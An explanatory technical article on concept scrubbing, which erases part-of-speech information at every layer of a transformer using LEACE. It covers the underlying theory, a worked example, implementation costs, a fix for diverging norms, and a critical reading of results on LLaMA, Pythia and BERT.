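# Concept scrubbing: erasing a concept at every layer of a transformer with LEACE

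## What it means to erase a concept linearly

Concept scrubbing measures how far a language model relies on a particular concept, such as the part of speech of each word. The experimenter edits the vectors at every layer of the model so that a linear classifier trained on them can no longer tell nouns from verbs, then checks how much worse the model predicts text. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced the procedure and the formula that makes it workable, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE). Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, had already been erasing concepts for some years, but from one layer at a time.

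### Hidden states and probes

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention part, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a feedforward network, which works on each token's vector separately. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a *hidden state*. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the work of block $l$ on a hidden state $x$ as two additions:

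$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(X^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{l}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $X^{l-1}$ stands for the hidden states of the token itself and of the tokens before it.

The plus signs mean that each block adds its output to the hidden state without replacing what was there. The state at any depth is therefore the initial vector plus every update so far, a sum that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out component by component. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so a part-of-speech signal in the initial vector can reach the tenth block even if none of the first nine acts on it.

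To find out whether hidden states carry a concept, researchers usually train a *linear probe*, a classifier that multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights and picks the class with the highest score. If the probe labels unseen tokens correctly, the hidden states contain the information in an easily readable form. Ferrando and colleagues point out that an accurate probe establishes a correlation between hidden states and labels but gives no evidence that the model's predictions depend on it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which probes scored above chance even on linguistically meaningless labels.

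### Amnesic probing and the trouble with INLP

Elazar and colleagues proposed testing whether a model uses a concept by removing the concept from its hidden states, letting the model continue from there, and measuring how its predictions change. If word prediction suffers, the model was using the concept. Little change means the concept was not an important part of how the model does the task.

The method includes controls for two weaknesses in the inference. First, almost any edit to a hidden state might hurt the model, so Elazar and colleagues also delete an equal number of randomly chosen directions and compare the damage. Second, the edit might remove properties that merely correlate with the concept, so they give the model back the true label as an extra input, retrain the layers after the edit, and check whether performance recovers.

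They erased concepts with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects every hidden state onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. That classifier can then no longer predict the concept. A new classifier usually still can, using some other direction, so INLP repeats both steps on the projected data until no new classifier beats guessing the most common class.

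Each round deletes about as many dimensions as the concept has classes, so the total grows with every round. In the experiments of Elazar and colleagues on BERT, an early transformer with 768-dimensional hidden states, erasing a 12-class version of part of speech took 264 dimensions. Erasing syntactic dependency labels took 738, nearly the whole space. The random control was then of little use as a comparison, because deleting 738 random directions cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%.

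INLP can also delete the wrong directions, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Suppose one feature of the hidden state encodes gender and predicts it perfectly, while a separate feature encodes profession. If profession happens to line up with gender for the points nearest the decision boundary, a gender classifier that maximises the gap between the classes will put some weight on profession, because that widens the gap. INLP then projects out a direction that combines the two features, which mixes gender into the profession feature. Later rounds cannot undo the mixing, and enough of them can shrink the hidden state to zero. A drop in performance after INLP is therefore weak evidence that the model was using the concept, and amnesic probing relies on that inference.

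This collateral damage also confined the method to a single layer. According to Belrose and colleagues, applying INLP at several layers of a transformer turns its output into gibberish. But erasing a concept at only one layer is often not enough. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from an early layer of BERT, probes on later layers could recover most of it.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found evidence that INLP may not need so many rounds. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, they removed gender from word vectors with a single projection, along the line between the average "male" vector and the average "female" one. This hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did and changed the rest of the space less. An exact condition for erasure explains why it works.

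### Linear guardedness

Suppose $X$ is a hidden state drawn at random from some body of text, and $Z$ is its concept label, coded as a vector with a one in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. *Linear guardedness* is the condition that no linear classifier predicts $Z$ from $X$ better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues measure "better" by expected loss and require that, for every convex loss function, no predictor $b + Ax$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

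$X$ linearly guards $Z$ exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Comparing the class means is therefore enough to check the condition, even though it covers infinitely many classifiers.

One direction of the proof takes a single line. Take any linear predictor $b + Ax$ and any convex loss $L$, and suppose that the class means $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z]$ all equal the overall mean $\mathbb{E}[X]$. Then

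$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + AX,\, Z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[L(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z],\, Z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_Z\big[L(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, Z)\big].$$

The first step applies Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average) within each class. In effect, this replaces every hidden state with the mean of its class, which cannot raise the loss. The second step uses the assumption that the class means are equal. The right-hand side is then the loss of a predictor that gives the same output for every input, so the original predictor cannot do better than the best constant guess.

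Conversely, if two class means differ, a constant prediction does not minimize cross-entropy, because shifting the weights slightly along the difference lowers the loss.

For labels in this zero-one coding, equal means are in turn the same thing as zero covariance between features and labels. The covariance of feature $i$ with class $j$ is

$$\text{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z = j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big),$$

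and since every class has some positive probability, this is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. Collect all these numbers in a matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$, the *cross-covariance matrix*. A concept is linearly erased when that matrix is zero.

### The LEACE formula

An eraser of the form $r(x) = Px + b$ turns the cross-covariance matrix into $P\Sigma_{XZ}$. It therefore succeeds if and only if $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Plenty of matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which erases the concept and everything else besides. Belrose and colleagues looked for the eraser that moves the hidden states least, in mean squared distance, and found that it has a closed form:

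$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. The superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. LEACE first centres the hidden state by subtracting the mean, then multiplies by $W$ to whiten it, so that every direction has the same variance and no two features correlate. It then projects the result onto the directions that co-vary with the labels, which keeps only the part linearly related to the concept. Finally, it multiplies this part by $W^{+}$ to undo the whitening and subtracts it from $x$.

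The result is optimal for every distance that comes from an inner product, including Euclidean distance, so nobody has to decide beforehand which directions of the hidden state matter most. The edit also has low rank. The label coordinates always sum to one, so their covariances with any feature sum to zero, and erasing a concept with $k$ classes removes at most $k - 1$ dimensions. For 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still beat the majority guess afterwards.

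The condition $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ determines which directions the projection $P$ must collapse, but not which subspace it projects onto. Earlier linear erasers all used orthogonal projections, which move each point perpendicularly onto a subspace. The usual argument for them is that they give the nearest point in a given subspace. However, the best subspace for erasure is usually not perpendicular to the collapsed directions, which makes the projection *oblique*.

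Spectral attribute removal (SAL), introduced by Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, is the orthogonal projection method most similar to LEACE. It applies a singular value decomposition to $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which ranks directions in the hidden space by how strongly they co-vary with the labels, and projects out an adjustable number of the top ones. In its full-rank form, SAL removes every direction with nonzero covariance, so it achieves linear guardedness, as LEACE does. But it changes the representation more than LEACE, because it ignores how the features correlate with each other and has no bias term to keep the mean of the data in place.

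### Four points

Belrose and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. The first feature $x_1$ and the label $z$ are independent, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The second feature is their sum, $x_2 = x_1 + z$. The four equally likely points are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) with label 1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) with label −1.

The class means, (0, 1) and (0, −1), differ only in the vertical direction, so any eraser has to collapse that direction. The orthogonal eraser sets the second coordinate to zero, as full-rank SAL would here. The oblique eraser sets the second coordinate equal to the first.

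| Point | Label | Orthogonal eraser | Squared distance | Oblique eraser (LEACE) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | 4 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | 4 | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Mean | | | 2 | | 1 |

Both erasers remove all information about the label, because every location they move points to receives one point with each label. But the mean squared distance the points move is twice as large with the orthogonal eraser.

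Putting the numbers into the LEACE formula shows where the saving comes from. The mean is zero, the covariance matrix of the features has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the cross-covariance with the label is the column (0, 1). When the covariance matrix is invertible, the square roots in the formula cancel, and the amount subtracted is

$$\Sigma_{XZ}\,\big(\Sigma_{XZ}^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XZ}\big)^{-1}\,\Sigma_{XZ}^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\,x = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ x_2 - x_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

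Since $x_2 - x_1 = z$, LEACE subtracts only the label. The orthogonal eraser subtracts all of $x_2$, including a copy of $x_1$ that is unrelated to the concept. The value of $x_1$ survives in the first coordinate, but a trained network's weights are fixed, so any part of it that takes its input from the second coordinate now gets zero.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee of LEACE covers linear classifiers, on the distribution of hidden states that the experimenter used to fit the eraser, and nothing more.

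A different arrangement of four points illustrates the first restriction. Suppose (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are in one class and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are in the other. Both class means are (0, 0), so the cross-covariance is zero and LEACE leaves every point unchanged. Yet the product of the two coordinates identifies the class without error. Even for linear classifiers, the theorem covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. A line separating (1, 1) from the other points classifies three of the four correctly, although a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would make the same prediction for every point.

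A little nonlinearity can recover the erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows this with data clustered in the four quadrants. A linear classifier with four output classes can identify the quadrant, which reveals the erased label. The only nonlinear step is picking the highest-scoring class. In practice, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues found that a small neural network could recover gender from word vectors with 85% accuracy after INLP.

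The second restriction arises because the means and covariances in the formula are averages over a particular sample of text. On a different kind of text, the class means may no longer coincide. They may also differ within part of the original sample. *Null It Out* notes that a set of biographies can be guarded for gender as a whole while a classifier trained only on the nurses' biographies still does better than chance at predicting gender.

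The restriction to linear classifiers is the more serious of the two for a transformer, because the next block is not linear. Even when a linear probe can't detect the concept in the hidden states, the block's attention and feedforward parts can transform them so that a linear probe can detect it in the output.

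## How the eraser is applied layer by layer, and what it costs to run

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, measured how much of an erased concept the next block restores in Wav2Vec2, a transformer for speech recognition. When they erased the speaker's gender from each layer's input, linear probes on that input scored close to chance, but probes on the output of the early layers recovered gender almost entirely. Concept scrubbing puts a separate eraser at every layer because a block can restore what was erased from its input.

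### The algorithm

The experimenter needs a model with $\ell$ blocks, a sample of text and a concept label for every token. The algorithm of Belrose and colleagues then works through the model from bottom to top:

1. Embed the text, which gives each token its initial vector. Call these states $H_1$.
2. Fit a LEACE eraser on $H_1$ and the labels. This gives a mean $\mu_1$ and a matrix $P_1$.
3. Replace every state $h$ in $H_1$ with $P_1(h - \mu_1) + \mu_1$.
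4. Run the first block on the changed states to get $H_2$.
5. Fit a new eraser on $H_2$ with the same labels, apply it, run the second block, and continue in this way to the last block.

The result is a list of $\ell$ erasers. To measure how much the model relies on the concept, the experimenter runs it on fresh text with every eraser applied. This stage needs no concept labels, because each eraser is now a fixed affine map.

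Belrose and colleagues warn that fitting all the erasers to hidden states recorded in a single run of the unmodified model may fail to erase the concept, though it would take less compute. An edit at one layer changes the distribution of hidden states at every later layer, so the later erasers would use class means that no longer apply.

As a made-up example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the concept has two classes. The first coordinate encodes the token's own class, and the second carries an unrelated hint about the next token's class. An attention head in the first block adds the previous token's state to the current one. In the unmodified model, the class means at layer 2 then differ by (1, 1), with (1, 0) coming from the token itself and (0, 1) from the previous token. An eraser fitted at that layer collapses only the direction (1, 1).

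With the eraser at layer 1 switched on, the first coordinate becomes a constant. This removes the token's own contribution but leaves the neighbour's, so the class means at layer 2 differ by (0, 1). A layer 2 eraser fitted on the unmodified model does not collapse that direction, so a linear probe can find the concept again. An eraser fitted after the layer 1 edit would have collapsed it.

The example also illustrates one way a block can restore an erased concept. LEACE removes a token's label from that token's own hidden state, but the label may still be predictable from the states of neighbouring tokens, and attention can move that information back.

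### Where the eraser sits

In the algorithm as written, the erased state replaces the original and enters the next block, so the edit stays in the residual stream. In their experiments on LLaMA and Pythia models, however, Belrose and colleagues applied the eraser to each block's input "immediately after normalization". Normalization rescales each hidden state to a standard size before attention or the feedforward network reads it. In these models it acts on a copy: attention reads the normalized copy, and the block adds the result to the original. With normalization $N$ and eraser $r$, the first half of the block becomes

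$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}\big(r(N(X^{l-1}))\big).$$

The first term on the right, $x^{l-1}$, never passes through the eraser.

A good reason to erase after normalization is that attention begins by multiplying its input by fixed matrices, so if the input is linearly guarded, the products are too. Erasing before normalization does not ensure this, because dividing each vector by its own length is not linear. For example, suppose one class has the states (3, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other has (1, 0) twice. Both class means are (1, 0). Scaling every vector to length one changes the means to (0, 0) and (1, 0), which makes the classes linearly distinguishable.

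The drawback is that part-of-speech information in the initial vector can travel along the residual stream past every eraser to the output head, the final layer that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. In LLaMA, the feedforward network receives $x^{\text{mid}}$, which contains the unedited $x^{l-1}$, through its own normalization step, so it can also access the concept unless a second eraser is applied there.

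These conclusions are inferred from the paper's wording. The released code may contain additional erasers, for example before the feedforward network.

| Part of the model | Eraser on the stream (algorithm as written) | Eraser after normalization (as the experiments describe it) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention input | Erased, but normalization may partly undo it | Erased |
| Feedforward input | Erased before attention, which may add the concept back | Not erased, unless the code has a second eraser |
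| Residual stream | Erased at the start of each block | Not erased |
| Output head | Erased before the last block, which may add the concept back | Not erased |

Even in the algorithm as written, the output head receives states that have not been erased, because the loop erases the input of the last block, runs the block and stops. Krishnan and colleagues avoided this by erasing the output of every layer, including the last. The head of their speech models is a single linear layer, so the erased states guard gender from it too.

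If the experiments on LLaMA and Pythia left the residual stream unedited, they measured how much the blocks depend on reading part of speech from their inputs. In that case, part-of-speech information could still reach the output head directly from the initial vector, so the loss may have increased less than it would if the concept were missing from the stream altogether.

### Labels, memory and compute

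Every token in the fitting sample needs a label. Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on $2^{22}$ tokens, about 4.2 million, and evaluated the models on another $2^{22}$. The text came from the Pile for Pythia and from a replication of LLaMA's training corpus for LLaMA. Neither corpus has part-of-speech tags, so they generated tags with a SpaCy model. If the tagger systematically confuses two classes, the erasers remove the concept as defined by those faulty labels.

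Labels are easier to get in other settings. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) scrubbed syntactic structure from a small translation model with three encoder and three decoder layers. They generated 9,000 sentences from a hand-written grammar that also produced each sentence's syntax tree, so they could take the labels from the trees. Krishnan and colleagues needed only one label per recording, the speaker's gender.

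Memory is the larger expense. Belrose and colleagues stored the current layer's hidden states for the whole sample, so that each block had to process the text only once during fitting. This took up to 500 GB of memory or disk space. The alternative is to store nothing and run the text from the beginning again for every new eraser. Fitting the eraser at layer $l$ then takes $l - 1$ block passes over the sample, and the total for $\ell$ layers is

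$$0 + 1 + \dots + (\ell - 1) = \frac{\ell(\ell - 1)}{2}.$$

Without stored states, a 32-layer model needs 496 block passes instead of 31. The ratio for $\ell$ layers is $\ell/2$, so a 60-layer model would need 30 times as much block computation.

*LEACE* also states that the necessary statistics can be computed in a streaming fashion, without storing all the hidden states. This applies within a single layer. Means and covariances are built from sums over tokens, so a program can add each batch's contribution and then discard the batch. According to PyPI's *concept erasure* page, the running sums take memory proportional to $d^2$, where $d$ is the dimension of the hidden state, and the finished eraser takes memory proportional to $dk$ for $k$ classes. With 4,096 dimensions and 18 classes, that is roughly 17 million numbers for the sums and 74,000 for the eraser.

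A layer's eraser isn't finished until the last batch has gone through, and the next layer's states depend on that eraser. Every token therefore has to go through the eraser in a second pass, with its hidden state either loaded from storage or recomputed. Krishnan and colleagues report that they went through the whole dataset once to fit a layer's eraser, then again to erase gender and feed the result to the next layer.

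Once fitted, the erasers add little computation to running the model. Each eraser uses a low-rank matrix to compute what it subtracts from the hidden state. This takes two multiplications by thin matrices, far less computation than the block itself requires.

Concept scrubbing also takes programming work. Belrose and colleagues found they had to write separate scrubbing code for each model family, and did so for LLaMA and for GPT-NeoX, the architecture of the Pythia models. The documentation on PyPI calls this code "a bit messy" and says the developers will probably reorganise it. The open-source software index ecosyste.ms recorded the project's last update in January 2025, and SourcePulse's *concept-erasure by EleutherAI* has since listed it as inactive. Researchers who want to scrub a model with a different architecture will probably have to write their own scrubbing code.

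### Diverging norms

In early experiments by Belrose and colleagues, LEACE made the hidden states grow without limit at specific layers of some models, until the models' outputs became NaN ("not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result). SAL never caused this, although it harmed the models' predictions more on average.

They attribute the difference to the type of projection. SAL's orthogonal projection can shorten a vector but never lengthen it, while LEACE's oblique projection can do either. In the four-point example from the previous section, LEACE moves (1, 0) to (1, 1), which increases the length from 1 to about 1.41.

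Their repair starts with a check on total variance, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. If the LEACE matrix $P$ would make the total variance of the hidden states larger than before, they mix it with the SAL matrix $Q$:

$$P' = \alpha P + (1 - \alpha)\,Q.$$

They choose $\alpha$ by solving a quadratic equation so that erasure leaves the total variance unchanged. A suitable value between 0 and 1 always exists because $Q$ alone never raises the total variance and the total changes smoothly with $\alpha$.

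The mixture still erases the concept. An eraser works if it sends the cross-covariance matrix to zero, and both $P$ and $Q$ do:

$$P'\Sigma_{XZ} = \alpha P\Sigma_{XZ} + (1 - \alpha)\,Q\Sigma_{XZ} = 0.$$

The mixture also moves the hidden states no further than SAL does, measured by mean squared distance. Belrose and colleagues report that the repair solved the problem in practice.

The reason for the repair is less clear, because erasure can lengthen some vectors without raising the total variance. In the four-point example, the squared lengths are 5, 1, 1 and 5 before erasure, with a mean of 3, and all four are 2 after LEACE. Two points have moved further from the origin, but the total variance has dropped from 3 to 2.

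The same holds for any dataset, as a short calculation shows. The calculation is not in the paper. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the hidden states and $\Pi$ for the orthogonal projection $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ in the LEACE formula, and suppose for simplicity that $\Sigma$ is invertible. The whitening matrix is then $W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, and

$$P = I - \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P\,\Sigma^{1/2} = \Sigma^{1/2}(I - \Pi).$$

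The covariance matrix after erasure is therefore

$$P\Sigma P^{\top} = \Sigma^{1/2}(I - \Pi)\,\Sigma^{1/2} = \Sigma - \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{1/2}.$$

The matrix subtracted at the end has no negative eigenvalues, so the total variance cannot rise. LEACE splits each centred hidden state into two uncorrelated parts, one removed and one kept, whose variances add up to the original total. In the four-point example, LEACE removes a variance of 1 and keeps 2.

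An exactly computed LEACE eraser would therefore never trigger the repair on the data used to fit it. Since the repair did stop the divergence, the computed matrices were probably not exact. Rounding error is a plausible cause. Whitening divides each direction by its standard deviation, so where the hidden states hardly vary, it multiplies by very large numbers and amplifies any small error in the covariance.

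A difference between the fitting text and later text could also produce very long vectors. Suppose $x_1$ is always $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ in the fitting sample, and $x_2 = 100x_1 + z$, where $z$ is the label, as before. LEACE replaces $x_2$ with $100x_1$, which lowers the total variance on this sample from about 2 to about 1. But if a new text contains the state (1, 0), the eraser turns it into (1, 100). This is a less likely explanation for the divergence that Belrose and colleagues saw, because their check uses the covariance of the fitting sample. An exact eraser would pass that check, and the repair would leave its matrix unchanged.

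At any layer where the repair took effect, the eraser was partly SAL, so the loss measured for LEACE may be somewhat higher than it would be with LEACE alone. Belrose and colleagues do not report how many layers needed the repair.

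## What scrubbing part of speech did to language models

In the main test of concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech from seven language models. Three were Meta's LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the other four were different sizes of Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI built for studying language models. Both families came out in early 2023, so the results come from models much weaker than current ones.

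The spaCy tags follow Universal Dependencies, a scheme with classes such as noun, verb and determiner. Belrose and colleagues ran each model on the evaluation text in four conditions: no edit, LEACE, full-rank SAL and random erasure, which is the control from amnesic probing. For random erasure, they drew a new random subspace for each batch of text, with the same rank as the concept subspace, removed it at every layer and averaged the losses.

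| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Unigram baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

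Belrose and colleagues label these figures "perplexity", which normally means the exponential of the loss. They are actually the loss itself in bits per byte, the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes of text, so lower is better. Measuring per byte accounts for the different ways LLaMA and Pythia split text into tokens. At 0.69 bits per byte, the unscrubbed LLaMA 7B assigns the bytes of the text a geometric mean probability of about 62%. Scrubbing with LEACE lowers that to 30%, and scrubbing with SAL lowers it to 11%.

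Random erasure barely changes the loss, while LEACE raises it by at least one bit per byte in every model. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that such models "heavily rely on linearly encoded part-of-speech information". The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but its size is harder to interpret because some of the increase may come from damage that has little to do with part of speech.

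### Worse than word frequencies

The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency alone. After LEACE, the Pythia models with 160 million, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters do worse than this baseline, and after SAL, all seven models do.

Lost information alone cannot explain the rise of 2.93 bits per byte in Pythia 6.9B's loss. A predictor with no access to the context could still output word frequencies and score 2.66. The model scored 0.64 before scrubbing, so losing all information about the context would raise its loss by at most 2.66 − 0.64 = 2.02 bits per byte if it made the best use of what remained. At least 0.91 bits of the rise must therefore come from the model using the states it receives badly, by confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

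This doesn't prove that LEACE destroyed unrelated information, because the weights are frozen and a block trained with a part-of-speech signal may produce nonsense without it. That would be a form of reliance on the concept, but it means that the 2.93 bits don't measure how much part of speech helps in predicting text.

The LLaMA models still do better than the unigram baseline after scrubbing. LLaMA 7B loses a little under half of its advantage, which falls from 2.21 bits to 1.17, and the 30B model loses 59%. Larger LLaMA models might lose more because they depend more on part of speech, but they also have more layers to edit (60 in the 30B model, 32 in the 7B). Pythia has no such trend with size, since scrubbing harms the 1.4B model least and the 6.9B model most.

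Scrubbing raises the loss by 1.04 bits in LLaMA 7B and 2.93 bits in Pythia 6.9B, though the two models have nearly the same size, depth and loss before scrubbing. This difference is also hard to attribute to part of speech itself. The models were evaluated on different text samples, but both samples are mostly English, and part of speech is unlikely to be almost three times as useful in one as in the other.

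The design of the blocks may explain part of the difference. In Pythia, attention and the feedforward network read the same hidden state, and the block adds up their outputs (Billa, 2026, *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*). In LLaMA, the feedforward network reads the state after attention has added to it, so attention can reintroduce the erased concept. Erasing the concept from a block's input may therefore remove it more completely in Pythia, but Belrose and colleagues do not test this.

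### One concept, two erasers

In LLaMA 7B, full-rank SAL raises the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE raises it by 1.04, even though both leave the states linearly guarded. This difference suggests that the increase in loss reflects more than the absence of the concept.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL does more collateral damage than LEACE, and that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect of part of speech. SAL does not account for correlations and has no bias term, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes to the gap.

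The LEACE figure is closer to the effect of the concept than the SAL figure is, but it may still be too high. LEACE makes the smallest edit in mean squared distance, but that edit isn't necessarily the least harmful to the model's predictions, so a better eraser might produce a smaller rise.

LEACE also removes any information that is linearly correlated with the tags, and some of that is hard to call part of speech. For example, a few words such as "the" and "a" account for most determiners, so the mean state for determiners is close to an average of the states for those words. When LEACE moves that mean to the overall mean, it also removes much of what distinguishes "the" from other words. Elazar and colleagues raise the general worry that a network may not represent part of speech separately from other properties of the text.

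Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part-of-speech tags from BERT with INLP and tested it on filling in masked words. Accuracy fell by 74 percentage points for conjunctions and 66 for determiners, but by only 9 for nouns and 12 for verbs. In sentences they inspected by hand, the model predicted "rotate" in place of "and" and "say" in place of "of". They infer that part of speech matters more for predicting words from small, closed classes. But in a small class the tag nearly identifies the word, so erasing the tag also erases most of the information about which word it is.

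### The control matches rank but not size

Random erasure removes as many dimensions as LEACE, but it probably makes a much smaller edit. A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space contains, on average, a fraction $k/d$ of the variance of the hidden states. For about 17 dimensions, that is 0.4% of the variance in LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. It is 2.2% in Pythia 160M, which has 768 dimensions and is the model that random erasure harms most.

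Directions that encode a concept usually carry more variance than random ones. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) compares one learned direction with 500 random ones in each of five sets of text representations. The learned direction accounts for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while the random ones average 0.049% to 0.259%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) notes that the random control in a fine-tuning experiment has the same limitation: it matches the rank, the layers and the operation, but not the share of the residual stream that the projection removes.

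The best available comparison for LEACE and part of speech comes from BERT. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between hidden states before and after erasure. With masked words and 45 fine-grained tags, the similarity averaged 0.86 for LEACE and 0.97 for the random control.

These cosines give a rough estimate of each edit's size. An orthogonal projection that leaves a cosine of 0.97 removes $1 - 0.97^2$, or about 6%, of a vector's squared length. Any edit that leaves a cosine of 0.86 moves the vector by a squared distance of at least 26% of its squared length. The LEACE edit was therefore at least four times as large as the control, in squared distance. This difference in size could explain some of the extra harm LEACE does compared with random erasure.

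The random control in the LLaMA and Pythia experiment also removes the same subspace at every layer, while LEACE fits a new one at each layer. LEACE can therefore interfere with many more directions across the whole model than the control.

A fairer control would make random edits as large as the concept edits. Billa used one on BERT, matching the squared size of the erased part. The concepts were negation, sentiment and entailment, and LEACE erased a single direction from one layer at a time. Billa measured how much erasure shrank the distance between the states of paired inputs that differ in the concept. Erasing negation at layer 11 shrank it by 9.9%, compared with 0.1% for the control. Across the four layers Billa tabulates, the effects of LEACE ranged from 0.1% to 9.9%, while the control's average effect stayed between -0.7% and 0.7%.

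This makes it less likely that edit size alone explains the results. However, LEACE removes the direction that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, so it would shrink the distance between such pairs even if the model never used that direction. Billa presents the analysis only as supporting evidence. Belrose and colleagues did not run an energy-matched control on language-modelling loss, where it would matter most.

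### Erasing part of speech from BERT

Before scrubbing whole models, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. Unlike LLaMA and Pythia, BERT reads the text on both sides of a word. In this experiment it could also see the word it had to predict, so the task was mostly to reproduce the input.

LEACE affected word prediction mildly up to layer 8 and most strongly at layer 11. INLP, which removed about twenty times as many dimensions, did the most damage at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the model's use of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. They also point out that INLP removes too many dimensions for anyone to attribute its effect to the concept.

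Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, measured as the gap between INLP and random erasure. This doesn't necessarily locate the concept there, because the model can recover much of a concept erased early. When they erased coarse tags from one of the first seven layers, later probes came within 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. Erasure from higher layers left a gap of 17 to 46 points. A small effect at an early layer may therefore mean that later blocks restored the concept in time. Scrubbing every layer reduces this problem, but it can't show which layer's use of the concept matters, because all the edits act together.

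Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran the full amnesic probing procedure with LEACE, including both controls. They also tested mean projection, an orthogonal eraser that finds its directions from the class means. The word-prediction accuracies, in per cent, are as follows.

| Erased property | Word to predict | No edit | Random (LEACE rank) | LEACE | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse tags (12 classes) | Visible | 94.12 | 93.95 | 90.18 | 86.87 |
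| Fine tags (45) | Visible | 94.12 | 94.01 | 70.96 | 65.39 |
| Dependency labels (41) | Visible | 94.12 | 93.71 | 86.82 | 79.49 |
| Coarse tags (12) | Masked | 56.98 | 56.74 | 50.44 | 48.56 |
| Fine tags (45) | Masked | 56.98 | 56.58 | 37.60 | 34.20 |
| Dependency labels (41) | Masked | 56.98 | 56.54 | 48.20 | 44.61 |

The masked rows are more informative about language modelling because BERT has to infer those words from context. In these rows, erasing coarse tags lowers its score by 6.5 points and erasing fine tags lowers it by 19.4, while random erasure never lowers it by more than half a point. The orthogonal eraser does more harm than LEACE in every row, as SAL does in the language models.

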